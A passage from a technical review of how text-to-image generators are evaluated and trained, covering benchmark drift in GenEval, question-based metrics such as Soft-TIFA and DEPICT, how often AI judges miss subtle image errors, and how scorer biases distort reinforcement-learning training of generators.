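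The two scores nearly agree for the oldest generator but differ by 17.7 points for Gemini. The gains reported for new generators on GenEval are often only two or three points, so an error that large can easily reverse a ranking. Here, GenEval ranks Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people rank it first.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to newer images looking less and less like the detector's training photographs. In one of their examples, the detector classified a dining table generated by Bagel as a bench; tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. In another, it classified a toothbrush floating above a bus as a bird.

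But the gap would widen even if the detector were no worse on new images than on old ones. Suppose GenEval has always rejected 17% of correct images and accepted 17% of incorrect ones, which would fit its original 83% agreement with people. If people accept a share h of a generator's images, then

GenEval score = 0.83 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

The two kinds of error roughly cancel out for a weak generator, but a strong one produces hardly any incorrect images that could be accepted by mistake, so nearly all the errors lower its score. This formula comes within four points of all eight GenEval scores. The table and toothbrush examples do suggest that newer images cause new mistakes, but the widening gap is not good evidence of this.

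GenEval can no longer distinguish between the best generators. When Kamath and colleagues used longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a method for controlling generators as they produce an image, therefore relies on GenEval 2, the benchmark's successor, and uses GenEval as a secondary test.

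### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts built from templates, each with 3 to 10 elements. An element is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation, so "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. People marked each element in the generated images as right or wrong. The highest accuracy on individual elements was 85.3%, but no generator got every element right on more than 35.8% of prompts.

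Soft-TIFA, the metric that Kamath and colleagues propose for these prompts, asks one question per element and records the probability that the model gives the expected answer. It then averages the N probabilities in one of two ways:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle behind a cow" and the image shows the bicycle in front. The probabilities might be 0.98 for the bicycle, 0.95 for its colour, 0.97 for the cow and 0.30 for "behind". The arithmetic mean is 3.20 / 4 = 0.80, the same as for an image where all four probabilities are 0.80. The geometric mean is (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.30)^(1/4) ≈ 0.72.

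The geometric mean therefore penalises the wrong position more, but 0.72 still looks like a decent score for an image that a person would mark as wrong. The geometric mean drops sharply only when the model assigns the correct position a probability near zero. If the probability for "behind" were 0.001, the arithmetic mean would be 0.73 and the geometric mean 0.17.

One error lowers the geometric mean less when a prompt has more elements. With nine elements at 0.97 and one at 0.30, the mean is still 0.86. This may help explain why Soft-TIFA scores whole prompts too high. It gives Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average of 44.6%, while people found every element right in 31.0% of its images.

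Kamath and colleagues measured how well each metric separated fully correct images from the rest. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage.

| Model answering the questions | VQAScore | TIFA | Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | Soft-TIFA, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0% | 89.8% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 90.0% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
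| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 86.6% | 88.4% | 90.6% |

Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean beats VQAScore on all three Qwen models, and its 94.5% is also higher than the 91.2% that VQAScore gets with GPT-4o. But VQAScore is slightly ahead when both use GPT-4o, so the advantage of asking separate questions depends on the model.

All these figures overstate how well the metrics judge images, because prompt length alone predicts much of the outcome. Across the eight generators, people accepted an average of 43% of images for prompts with three elements and 1% for prompts with ten. A metric that ignored the images and ranked shorter prompts higher would have an AUROC of about 79%, calculated from the human results for each length.

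With all three Qwen models, VQAScore was also less accurate on generators released after the model that answers its question. If newer generators only made subtler mistakes, accuracy should have started falling at the same point for all three models, so this is better evidence of drift than GenEval's widening gap. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less. It did poorly on actions such as chasing, where it gave recent generators an average score of 31.4%, compared with 65.0% from people.

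### Questions whose right answer is "no"

GenEval 2 has no prompts with negation, and scoring with separate questions can fail badly on such prompts. DSG and many later metrics assume that the right answer to every question is "yes". If the prompt is "a bookshelf with no books" and the question is "Are there any books?", an image with books gets the higher score.

Ramos and colleagues measured this problem on NegBench, where a metric has to pick the right caption for a photograph out of four, so guessing would get 25%. With Qwen3.5-27B, VQAScore got 84.7%, DSG 34.7% and Soft-TIFA 19.1%. VQAScore avoids the problem because its single question contains the word "no". This version of Soft-TIFA differs slightly from the one in GenEval 2, since it uses questions that Ramos and colleagues generated and counts "yes" as the correct answer to all of them.

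DEPICT, their own metric, asks each question twice, once about the image and once about the prompt alone, and rewards agreement:

agreement = p_image × p_text + (1 − p_image) × (1 − p_text)

Here each p is the probability of "yes", assuming the model gives almost no probability to anything but "yes" and "no". If p_text for the bookshelf is 0.02, an image without books (p_image = 0.05) scores about 0.93, and an image full of books (p_image = 0.97) scores about 0.05. This rule alone raised accuracy on NegBench from 19.1% to 88.3%.

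DEPICT averages the agreement score with VQAScore. On GenAI-Bench the combination had a Spearman correlation of 0.720 with human ratings, compared with 0.698 for VQAScore alone. The gains on two other collections were too small to rule out chance. Ramos and colleagues point out that the same model answers from the image and from the prompt, so a mistake that affects both answers counts as agreement.

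### Newer models behind the same metric

VQAScore needs no training of its own, so anyone can run it on a newer model. The Spearman correlations that Ramos and colleagues report on three collections of human ratings show how much a newer model helps.

| Metric | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.392 |
| ImageReward | 0.340 | 0.621 | 0.275 |
| VQAScore (CLIP-FlanT5, 2024) | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
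| VQAScore (Qwen3-VL-4B) | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| VQAScore (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |

The larger Qwen model improves on the original everywhere, but the smaller one does worse on TIFA160. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest model tested, scored below its predecessors with nearly every metric.

VQAScore's lead over the preference scorers also holds on other data. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) compared the metrics on seven collections of human ratings. Even the original VQAScore had a higher Spearman correlation with the ratings than CLIPScore, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 on all seven. On long prompts, *TIT-Score* found that VQAScore's top three generators were the same as people's, while CLIPScore ranked one of them ninth.

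Faithfulness metrics can still disagree widely about individual images. *JoLT* (2026), which tests methods for generating high-resolution images, reports an average correlation of only 0.245 among nine such metrics. The compared methods may have produced images of similar quality, which would lower the correlations. Even so, a small difference on any one of these metrics is weak evidence that one method follows prompts better.

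VQAScore's clearest weakness is judging text in images. *FineGRAIN* (2025) had people mark whether images from five generators complied with their prompts. VQAScore matched their judgments on 57.7% of images overall, compared with 67.4% for a judge built on a vision-language model. When the prompt asked for text in the image, VQAScore's agreement with people fell below 30%. Agreement that far below 50% on a yes-or-no question suggests a consistent error, most likely that VQAScore scores misspelt or garbled text as correct.

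## Errors that prompted judges miss

An agreement rate measures how often a prompted judge agrees with people, but not which errors it misses. To find those, a researcher can add one known error to a correct image and check whether the verdict changes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark called FOCUS. FOCUS also covers written answers about images, but the figures below are all for generated images.

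### How FOCUS adds errors

Khan and colleagues took 750 prompts from seven image benchmarks, including MJ-Bench. Gemini 3 Pro Image made an image for each prompt, and people reviewed the images. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote instructions for adding an error, and Gemini 3 Pro Image edited the picture accordingly.

Annotators compared each edited image with the original. They kept an error if it was subtle but still deserved a lower score, and rejected it if it was too obvious or made no sense. If the edit didn't contradict the prompt, they labelled it harmless. This left 1,844 images with an error and 519 with a harmless edit. The errors fall into four groups:

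- Visual fidelity: an object, attribute, count or position is wrong. For example, a prompt puts a silver knife to the right of a basket, and the edit moves it to the left.
- Scene coherence: something is unfinished, missing or out of place, such as a digital multimeter in a Victorian laboratory.
- Physical plausibility: the scene breaks physical laws or common sense. A heavy bowling ball rests on a trampoline, but the fabric stays flat.
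- Text rendering: writing or symbols are wrong, such as "RESERVEB" for "RESERVED".

The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. In single-image scoring, a judge missed an error if it gave the edited image the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, which Khan and colleagues ran with the images in both orders, a judge missed an error if it did not choose the original. In a third format, the judge rated the edited image with the original as a reference, and missed the error if it gave a perfect score.

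The table shows the share of errors each judge missed. "Named criteria" means the judge gave separate verdicts on qualities such as completeness and match to the prompt.

| Format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, plain | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| Single image, named criteria | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Pairwise, plain | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
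| Pairwise, named criteria | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| With a reference image | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison on named criteria is the most reliable format. But miss rates aren't directly comparable across formats, because in a pairwise comparison, a judge that overlooks the error and picks an image at random still chooses the original half the time. A judge that detected 65% of the errors and guessed on the rest would have a miss rate of 17.5%, about the same as Gemini's best result.

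Single-image scoring is also lenient because it counts only an unchanged score as a miss, so a score that rises after the error is introduced counts as a detection. Some changes are probably noise, since Huang and colleagues found that newer judges' ratings often change when the same request is repeated.

### Harmless edits change the verdict too

Judges' reactions to the harmless edits show how much of their apparent error detection is real. A good judge would leave the score unchanged or declare a tie for these edits. The next table averages results across the four judges. In pairwise comparison, a judge reacts to an error by choosing the original and to a harmless edit by declaring either image the winner. When the judge has a reference, any score below perfect counts as a reaction.

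| Format | Reacted to an error | Reacted to a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| Single image, plain | 48% | 38% |
| Single image, named criteria | 61% | 51% |
| Pairwise, plain | 67% | 72% |
| Pairwise, named criteria | 77% | 86% |
| With a reference image | 73% | 66% |

In single-image scoring, naming the criteria raised both detection and false alarms by 13 points. A score change on any relevant criterion counts as a reaction, so a judge with several criteria has more chances to react to any image change, harmless or not. These results therefore don't show that named criteria help a judge distinguish real errors from harmless changes.

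In pairwise comparison, the judges declared a winner for most pairs in which the edit was harmless. Khan and colleagues don't report which image won. If it was usually the original, the judges may prefer unedited images, perhaps because editing leaves slight traces. That preference would then explain some of their success with real errors. A fairer test would compare an image with an error to one with a harmless edit, since both would have been edited.

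The reference results have a similar problem. When Khan and colleagues used a different correct image, instead of the original, as the reference, Gemini's miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen3.5's from 27.8% to 17.3%. They conclude that judges benefit from a reference that looks different. But such a reference also gives the judge more differences to deduct points for, and any deduction counts as a detection. Results for harmless edits with the new references would help show whether the judges are detecting more errors or just deducting more often.

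Other studies find that judges react to trivial differences. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a small irrelevant sticker changed ratings more than any change to the whole picture, such as brightening it. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the judges called far fewer ties than people did. Two judges agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, compared with 54% for two people. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a difference matters to people.

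A judge that reacts to trivial differences distorts a comparison of two generators most when it consistently prefers some trivial feature. *Draw and Tell* (2026), which trains generators to describe their own images, bases its main preference results on pairwise verdicts by Claude Opus 5.5. It compares fine detail only on prompts that all the compared models already get right. The paper also randomises which side each image appears on, which guards against position bias but not against a consistent preference for a trivial feature.

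### Hard errors, longer reasoning and written justifications

Physical plausibility was the hardest group for the judges in both single-image scoring and pairwise comparison, and scene coherence was the easiest. When given a reference image, the judges performed particularly poorly on text.

The groups overlap, so this ranking is only a rough guide. Moving a chef's hat from a dinosaur's head to a table counts as a scene coherence error, although it closely resembles moving the knife. In the trampoline prompt, the ball stretches the fabric downwards, so a judge could catch that error by checking the image against the prompt. Missing it doesn't prove the judge lacks knowledge of physics.

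More reasoning didn't reliably help the judges. When scoring single images with named criteria and a rubric, they did best at the medium reasoning setting and worse at the high one. In pairwise comparison, they generally did better at low or medium than at high. The main results all use the highest setting, so the judges might miss somewhat fewer errors at a moderate one.

A judge can also detect an error without lowering its score. To look for such cases, Khan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check whether the Gemini judge's justifications mentioned any mistake. Counting these mentions as detections reduced the misses only slightly, with the larger effect in single-image scoring. Even this count may overstate detection, because the mistake mentioned may not be the one added by the edit. Most missed errors apparently never appeared in the justification, so a coarse rating scale can't be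 the main reason for the misses.

### How far the miss rates apply

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest miss rate in eight of the nine combinations of format and instructions that Khan and colleagues tested. Gemini models also made the images, wrote the edit instructions and carried them out, so the judge may have had an advantage because the material was familiar. In plain single-image scoring, it also changed its score for harmless edits more often than the other judges did. It changed its score for 54% of errors and 45% of harmless edits, compared with 45% and 32% for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 did better as measured by the gap between the two figures, but there are too few harmless edits to rank the judges this way with confidence.

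The miss rates apply to subtle errors only. An ordinary set of generated images also contains obvious ones, which judges presumably catch more often.

FOCUS tested no learned preference scorers, but *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested them on spatial errors. GPT-5 wrote prompts with several spatial relations, then changed one or more of the relations. A generator made one image from each version, and people checked the pairs. The judge had to prefer the image that matched the original prompt.

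| Judge | Accuracy on 365 pairs |
|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.2% |
| VQAScore | 60.3% |
| HPSv3 | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% |

The margin of error is about five points, so the first three scorers did no better than guessing. The strongest prompted judges scored far higher, and also much higher than newer models did on FOCUS. Khan and colleagues selected subtle errors, which probably explains part of that difference. Accuracy also depends on the number of errors. GPT-5's was 92.4% when two or three relations were wrong and 85.5% when only one was.

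### Why judges overlook errors

One proposed reason that judges miss errors is that the image encoder keeps only coarse features. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) tested this by training probes (small predictors) on the internal activity of multimodal models. The encoders captured the arrangement of objects poorly, which could explain some spatial errors. But the paper attributes failures in counting and in telling similar categories apart mainly to the language model.

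Other studies also suggest that judges often fail to use details that the encoder has kept:

- In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the position of every data point in test charts from the encoder, but were less accurate inside the language model. Charts are much simpler than most generated images.
- *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 cases in which altering the image barely affected Qwen3-VL's answer. Probes on the encoders of six models could still tell altered from unaltered images with 72% to 79% accuracy. A probe can do this without identifying what changed, though, so the encoder may still have lost the detail that mattered.
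- Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that the evidence for the correct answer was readable in the middle layers of three models but hardly affected the output until the last layers. Many answers also stayed the same when they blurred the image heavily.

A second explanation is training on captions, which Parthasarathy and colleagues blamed for the failures on anatomy. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) points out that such training doesn't require a model to distinguish images that differ only in a small detail. Training on such images does help, as it should if this explanation is right. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80,000 pairs with altered spatial relations, and its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 95.8%. They made the test pairs in much the same way as the training pairs, so the improvement may be smaller on other images.

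Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLMs Need Words* that when models can name what they see, they reason from the name instead of comparing the images. The models also do badly on details they have no words for. One FOCUS edit changes a matte pink vase to a glossy one. A judge that has identified "a pink vase" might therefore not check how the surface reflects light.

Judges may also rely on what is usual. Roy and colleagues found a preference for familiar images, which fits this explanation. So does GPT-4o's answer that a sitting cat was standing, as the prompt had requested. A judge could accept "RESERVEB" for the same reason, or because it misread the B. Asking it to copy out the text without showing it the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

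These causes can act together. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) also concludes that failures on fine detail come from a combination of weaknesses.

### Newer models

When the newest models get easy questions wrong, most of their mistakes are still in perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Across all 18, errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). In another 8%, the model answered a more familiar version of the question.

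Images appear in 58% of the questions, so perception would cause many of the errors even if it were no harder than other skills. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, labelled the causes of the errors, and a second model gave the same label in 84% of cases.

Kelly and colleagues also found that more reasoning helps much less with images than with mathematics and symbolic tasks. They grouped questions into sets of four similar ones and measured how often a model answered a whole set correctly on repeated tries. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from low to high improved this figure by 42.4 points in mathematics and symbolic tasks but only 3.1 in vision. This fits the FOCUS result that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help judges.

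The exam doesn't test judging, which may be harder. A question about how many mugs have no steam directs the model to the steam, but a judge rating a picture of mugs has to check the steam without that cue.

Some perception tasks are difficult for models even when the question is direct. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models. The best, GPT-6 Astra, gave at least one correct answer in three tries on 65.6% of questions. No model exceeded 27.5% on counting. The benchmark excludes questions that models already answered reliably, so these figures describe only hard cases.

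Recent tests of judges are more encouraging, especially when the judge receives a checklist. In *KnowVis* (2026), the judge matched people on 94.5% of checklist questions and 88.1% of verdicts on whole images. In *InfoEdit* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human majority on 91% to 93% of edited infographics. *GenPuzzle* (2026) compared three judges on generated solutions to visual puzzles. It chose Gemini 3.1 Pro because its scores were closer to human scores than those of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL, but still recommends manual review of ambiguous cases. These results are compatible with FOCUS because the three papers did not select images for having a single subtle error.

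A second judge may not catch the errors that the first one misses. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), InternVL3.5-8B, a small multimodal model, picked the best of 16 images for each prompt. People found these images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than single images from a specially trained version of the same generator. The gap disappeared when Qwen3-VL-8B judged the images, because it accepted more of the first model's mistakes. The two models come from different developers, but both use a Qwen3 language model.

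## Training generators on these judges, and reducing the biases

Even a small bias in a judge can matter when a generator is trained on its verdicts, because the training changes the generator. A mistake in best-of-N selection leaves the user with a worse image but does not affect the generator.

### How verdicts change a generator

Many recent methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used it to train FLUX.1-dev. Each training step has four parts:

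1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, eight in this case.
2. The judge scores each image.
3. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the generator's weights so that images with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each change and adds a penalty for moving far from the original generator.

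FLUX normally makes the same image whenever it starts from the same noise, so the training software adds randomness during generation to make the eight images differ.

Suppose four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26 would give the same advantages, so these tiny gaps affect training as much as gaps twenty times larger. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage". Even if the four images are equally good, the generator learns from whatever separates their scores, which may be slightly stronger colours.

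Random errors largely cancel over many prompts, but a bias keeps pushing the generator in the same direction. Suppose 1% of a generator's images are oversaturated, and each update raises the odds of oversaturation by 1%. After 500 updates, the odds are 1.01^500 ≈ 145 times higher, and about 59% of the images are oversaturated. The penalty for leaving the original generator would slow the change, but these invented numbers show how a barely measurable bias can come to affect most of a generator's images.

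The judge may also become less reliable as the generator is trained. *ROCM* (2025), which trains fast generators on human preferences, attributes this to generators that differ so much from the original model that their images no longer resemble the judge's training data. It addresses this by penalizing differences from the original model more strongly.

Developers can also skip the sampling and comparison, because a learned preference scorer is a differentiable function. Software can calculate directly how to change the image to raise its score, as Xu and colleagues did with ImageReward. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that such methods often over-optimise and produce overly detailed images with fine-grained noise.

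### Scores that rise while images get worse

Researchers call this problem reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse or to have undesirable patterns. Stopping training early limits reward hacking but does not remove its cause.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on several judges, using the same 5,000 prompts each time. They measured faithfulness with GenEval and with their own UniGenBench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks images against specific points in 600 prompts.

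| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| HPS v2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

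Training on HPS v2 lowered both measures of faithfulness. The score on GenEval's counting prompts fell from 71.56 to 62.81. But the trained generator scored higher than the original on PickScore and the aesthetic predictor, so a developer who checked only those two would have missed the loss. The images also became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160 while the HPS v2 score kept rising.

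*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with Janus-Pro-7B, a multimodal model that also generates images. GPT-4o rated the results on WISE, a set of prompts that require general knowledge, such as one for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival. The artifact judge in the table is a model prompted to look for distortions.

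| Training signal | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS v2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS v2 and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS v2 and artifact judge | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Training with HPS v2 made the images prettier but less realistic and slightly less faithful. The smaller Janus-Pro-1B improved on all three ratings after the same training, with realism rising from 0.355 to 0.452. A flawed scorer may still help a weak generator because the generator has more room to improve.

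Hong and colleagues saw distortions such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and merged objects under every training signal they tried, including HPS v2, an object detector and a multimodal model that checks whether the image matches the prompt. The detector and the multimodal model also led to simpler scenes centred on a few objects.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) tracked a generator with PickScore, which it had kept out of the training. PickScore rose along with the training score at first, but later stalled or fell. The generator had started adding people nobody had requested and drifting towards an anime style. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that training on PickScore may produce more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, even for harmless prompts, because PickScore's data came from the Pick-a-Pic app, where users could write whatever they liked.

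Training can also reduce variety, because the generator isn't rewarded for images that score below average. *HPSv3++* reports that images grew more alike during training on HPSv3, and that the standard deviation of their scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. When scores are closer together, the scorer's errors have more influence over which image wins.

*Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) largely avoided this loss by optimising only the starting noise. With the aesthetic predictor as the training signal, the images kept 99.2% of their variety by one measure and 99.7% by another. Training on PickScore also raised the ImageReward score. But optimising only the noise doesn't remove a scorer's bias, since Mannering and colleagues got attractive faces for the prompt "an unattractive face" just by searching for better noise.

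Most of these findings rest on other automatic judges or the researchers' inspection of the images. They clearly show that a scorer's ratings can fail to reflect faithfulness, but they are weaker evidence of how much ordinary users would mind.

### Pref-GRPO and win rates

Wang and colleagues replaced scores with pairwise comparisons. Their judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares the eight images in pairs, and each image's win rate serves as its score:

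win rate = number of wins / (number of images − 1)

An image that beats five of the other seven has a win rate of 5/7, or about 0.71. The software then computes advantages from the win rates as before.

Pref-GRPO had the best result on every measure in the table of FLUX results. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wider spread of win rates, which run from 0 to 1, while HPS v2 scores are close together. That explanation is incomplete, because the software divides by the standard deviation in both cases. Multiplying every HPS v2 score by 100 would therefore widen the spread without changing any of the advantages. Win rates also run from 0 to 1 even for eight nearly identical images, if the judge ranks them consistently.

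Win rates limit the influence of an extreme score. Among eight images, an outlier's advantage can reach 2.65 when it is computed from raw scores, but the winner's advantage is always 1.53 when it is computed from win rates and the comparisons give a consistent ranking. A judge may also be more accurate when it compares two images directly.

Wang and colleagues separated these effects by converting ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates, which kept the judge the same. Training on the raw scores had made the images unnaturally dark, and the conversion greatly reduced this. But it raised the UniGenBench score by only 0.70 points, while switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.14. The win rates seem to help with the visual drift, and the pairwise judge accounts for most of the gain in faithfulness.

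Pref-GRPO also tolerates some random error. When the researchers reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, its UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This doesn't test a consistent bias, which wouldn't cancel out as random errors can. Gemini's grading matched the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 points, but the annotators didn't compare the trained generators' images.

### Scorers and prompted judges as training signals

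Pairwise comparison takes extra time at every training step. Wang and colleagues measured the judging time per step, with four groups of images in each step.

| Images per group | Single-image scores | Time | Pairwise comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

The extra four seconds are acceptable on a server with several GPUs. With a commercial model that charges for each request, one pass through 5,000 prompts with 28 comparisons each would take 140,000 requests, or 280,000 with both image orders. Based on the figures in the table, Wang and colleagues appear to have had the model judge each pair only once. Any position bias should then act mostly as random error, because an image's place in the group is unrelated to its style.

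Whole-number ratings from a prompted judge cause another problem. If the judge gives all eight images a 7, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt. If it gives one image an 8 and the rest a 7, that image gets the maximum advantage of 2.65, even if it is only slightly better. A learned preference scorer avoids most such ties and is faster.

But a developer can tell a prompted judge what to look for, including errors that a scorer has learned to ignore. Neither kind is best for every purpose. In MJ-Bench's training test, HPS v2.1 came first on faithfulness and last on safety. Training on a multimodal model can also lead to over-optimisation, as the dark images from training on UnifiedReward show.

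### Several wordings of the same question

In *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o the same question in several ways and averaged the answers, to make the prompted judge less sensitive to wording. Their method also targets overconfidence, where a judge gives one image a 95% chance of being better but is right much less often.

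The weight of each wording depends on the kind of image. The method sorts images into groups by their CLIP vectors, then uses a few human-labelled pairs to learn which wordings work best for each group. For pictures of fields and skies, for example, it gave the most weight to an instruction that casts the judge as a landscape artist. If two wordings give image A a 0.9 and a 0.6 chance of winning, and their weights for this kind of picture are 0.25 and 0.75, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675.

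The table gives results on HPS v2's test pairs with ten wordings and 20 labelled pairs. Calibration error is the average gap between the judge's stated confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One random wording | 66.7% | 0.260 |
| Best wording on the labelled pairs | 81.2% | 0.127 |
| Plain average of ten wordings | 80.4% | 0.142 |
| Weighted by kind of image | 82.0% | 0.091 |

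Plain averaging, which needs no labels, accounts for about nine tenths of the gain in accuracy over a randomly chosen wording. The weighting mainly improves calibration, which is useful to anyone who wants to accept confident verdicts and send the rest to human reviewers.

Slyman and colleagues also used MJ-Bench's demographic images, where neither image in a pair should win, so the ideal confidence is 50%. The average confidence was 83.9% with a random wording, 70.5% with the weighted method and 65.6% with the plain average. Neither the weighted method nor the plain average can remove a bias that GPT-4o shows under every wording, and both need ten requests instead of one.

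### Smaller judges trained for the job

Tu and colleagues used their step-by-step GPT-4o judge to grade 14,000 images, then trained the small open model MiniCPM-V-2.6 to imitate it. This technique, called distillation, mainly reduces cost, but the researchers also had to correct a bias in GPT-4o's grades. GPT-4o gave 42.8% of the images a 9, and a model trained on such grades tends to rate everything highly, so they repeated examples with less common grades until all grades were equally frequent.

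The distilled judge's Spearman correlation with the average of three human annotators was 0.580, compared with 0.555 for VIEScore run on GPT-4o. Without the correction for uneven grades, it reached only 0.477. Its lead is small and depends on the annotator, since VIEScore agreed better with one of the three (0.552 against 0.533). Still, a model that anyone can run did about as well as a commercial one. Distillation can also pass on errors, such as GPT-4o's high mark for the cat that should have been standing but was sitting.

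LLaVA-Reward, which Zhou and colleagues built on Phi-3.5-vision, takes only the prompt and the image, without grading instructions. The small network that outputs the score also takes the image tokens as input, because Phi-3.5-vision, like LLaVA-1.5, processes the image before the prompt. Separate sets of added weights handle faithfulness, defects and safety, so a user can still choose which of these qualities to score.

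On MJ-Bench's faithfulness pairs, LLaVA-Reward was right 66.1% of the time when ties counted as errors and 66.2% when ties were excluded, so it gave almost no ties. GPT-4o scored 61.5% and 62.5%. A version of LLaVA-Reward without the link back to the image did slightly better on faithfulness (68.2%), but worse on defects and much worse on safety, where its accuracy with ties as errors was 39.7% instead of 55.2%. On TIFA160, LLaVA-Reward ordered 71.3% of pairs correctly and VQAScore 71.6%, so preference training gave no clear advantage over VQAScore for faithfulness alone.

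### When combining judges helps

Suppose two judges each pick the right image in 70% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and are right on 84% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair but are still right on only 70% of them. Averaging the two judges' scores with equal weights halves a bias that only one of them has, but doesn't reduce a bias they share.

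Scorers and prompted judges seem likely to differ in useful ways. Scorers often favour attractive images but have no position bias, while a prompted judge can follow an instruction to ignore looks. The artifact judge of Hong and colleagues supports this. They prompt Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the score. On 202 pairs in which people had found artifacts in only one image, the judge scored the clean image higher 80% of the time, counting ties as half right, compared with 68% for ImageReward, 53% for HPS v2 and 42% for the aesthetic predictor. The 80% may be somewhat high, because they tuned the judge's instruction on about 200 images that may overlap with the test pairs.

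Adding this judge to HPS v2 during training raised the realism rating of Janus-Pro-7B's images from 0.475 to 0.661, above the untrained model's 0.547. The aesthetics rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582, probably in part because the colours became less exaggerated. Adding the object detector instead improved all three ratings, but the images still looked oversaturated. Similarly, in the FLUX experiments, adding CLIP to HPS v2 restored the lost faithfulness but only partly reduced the oversaturation.

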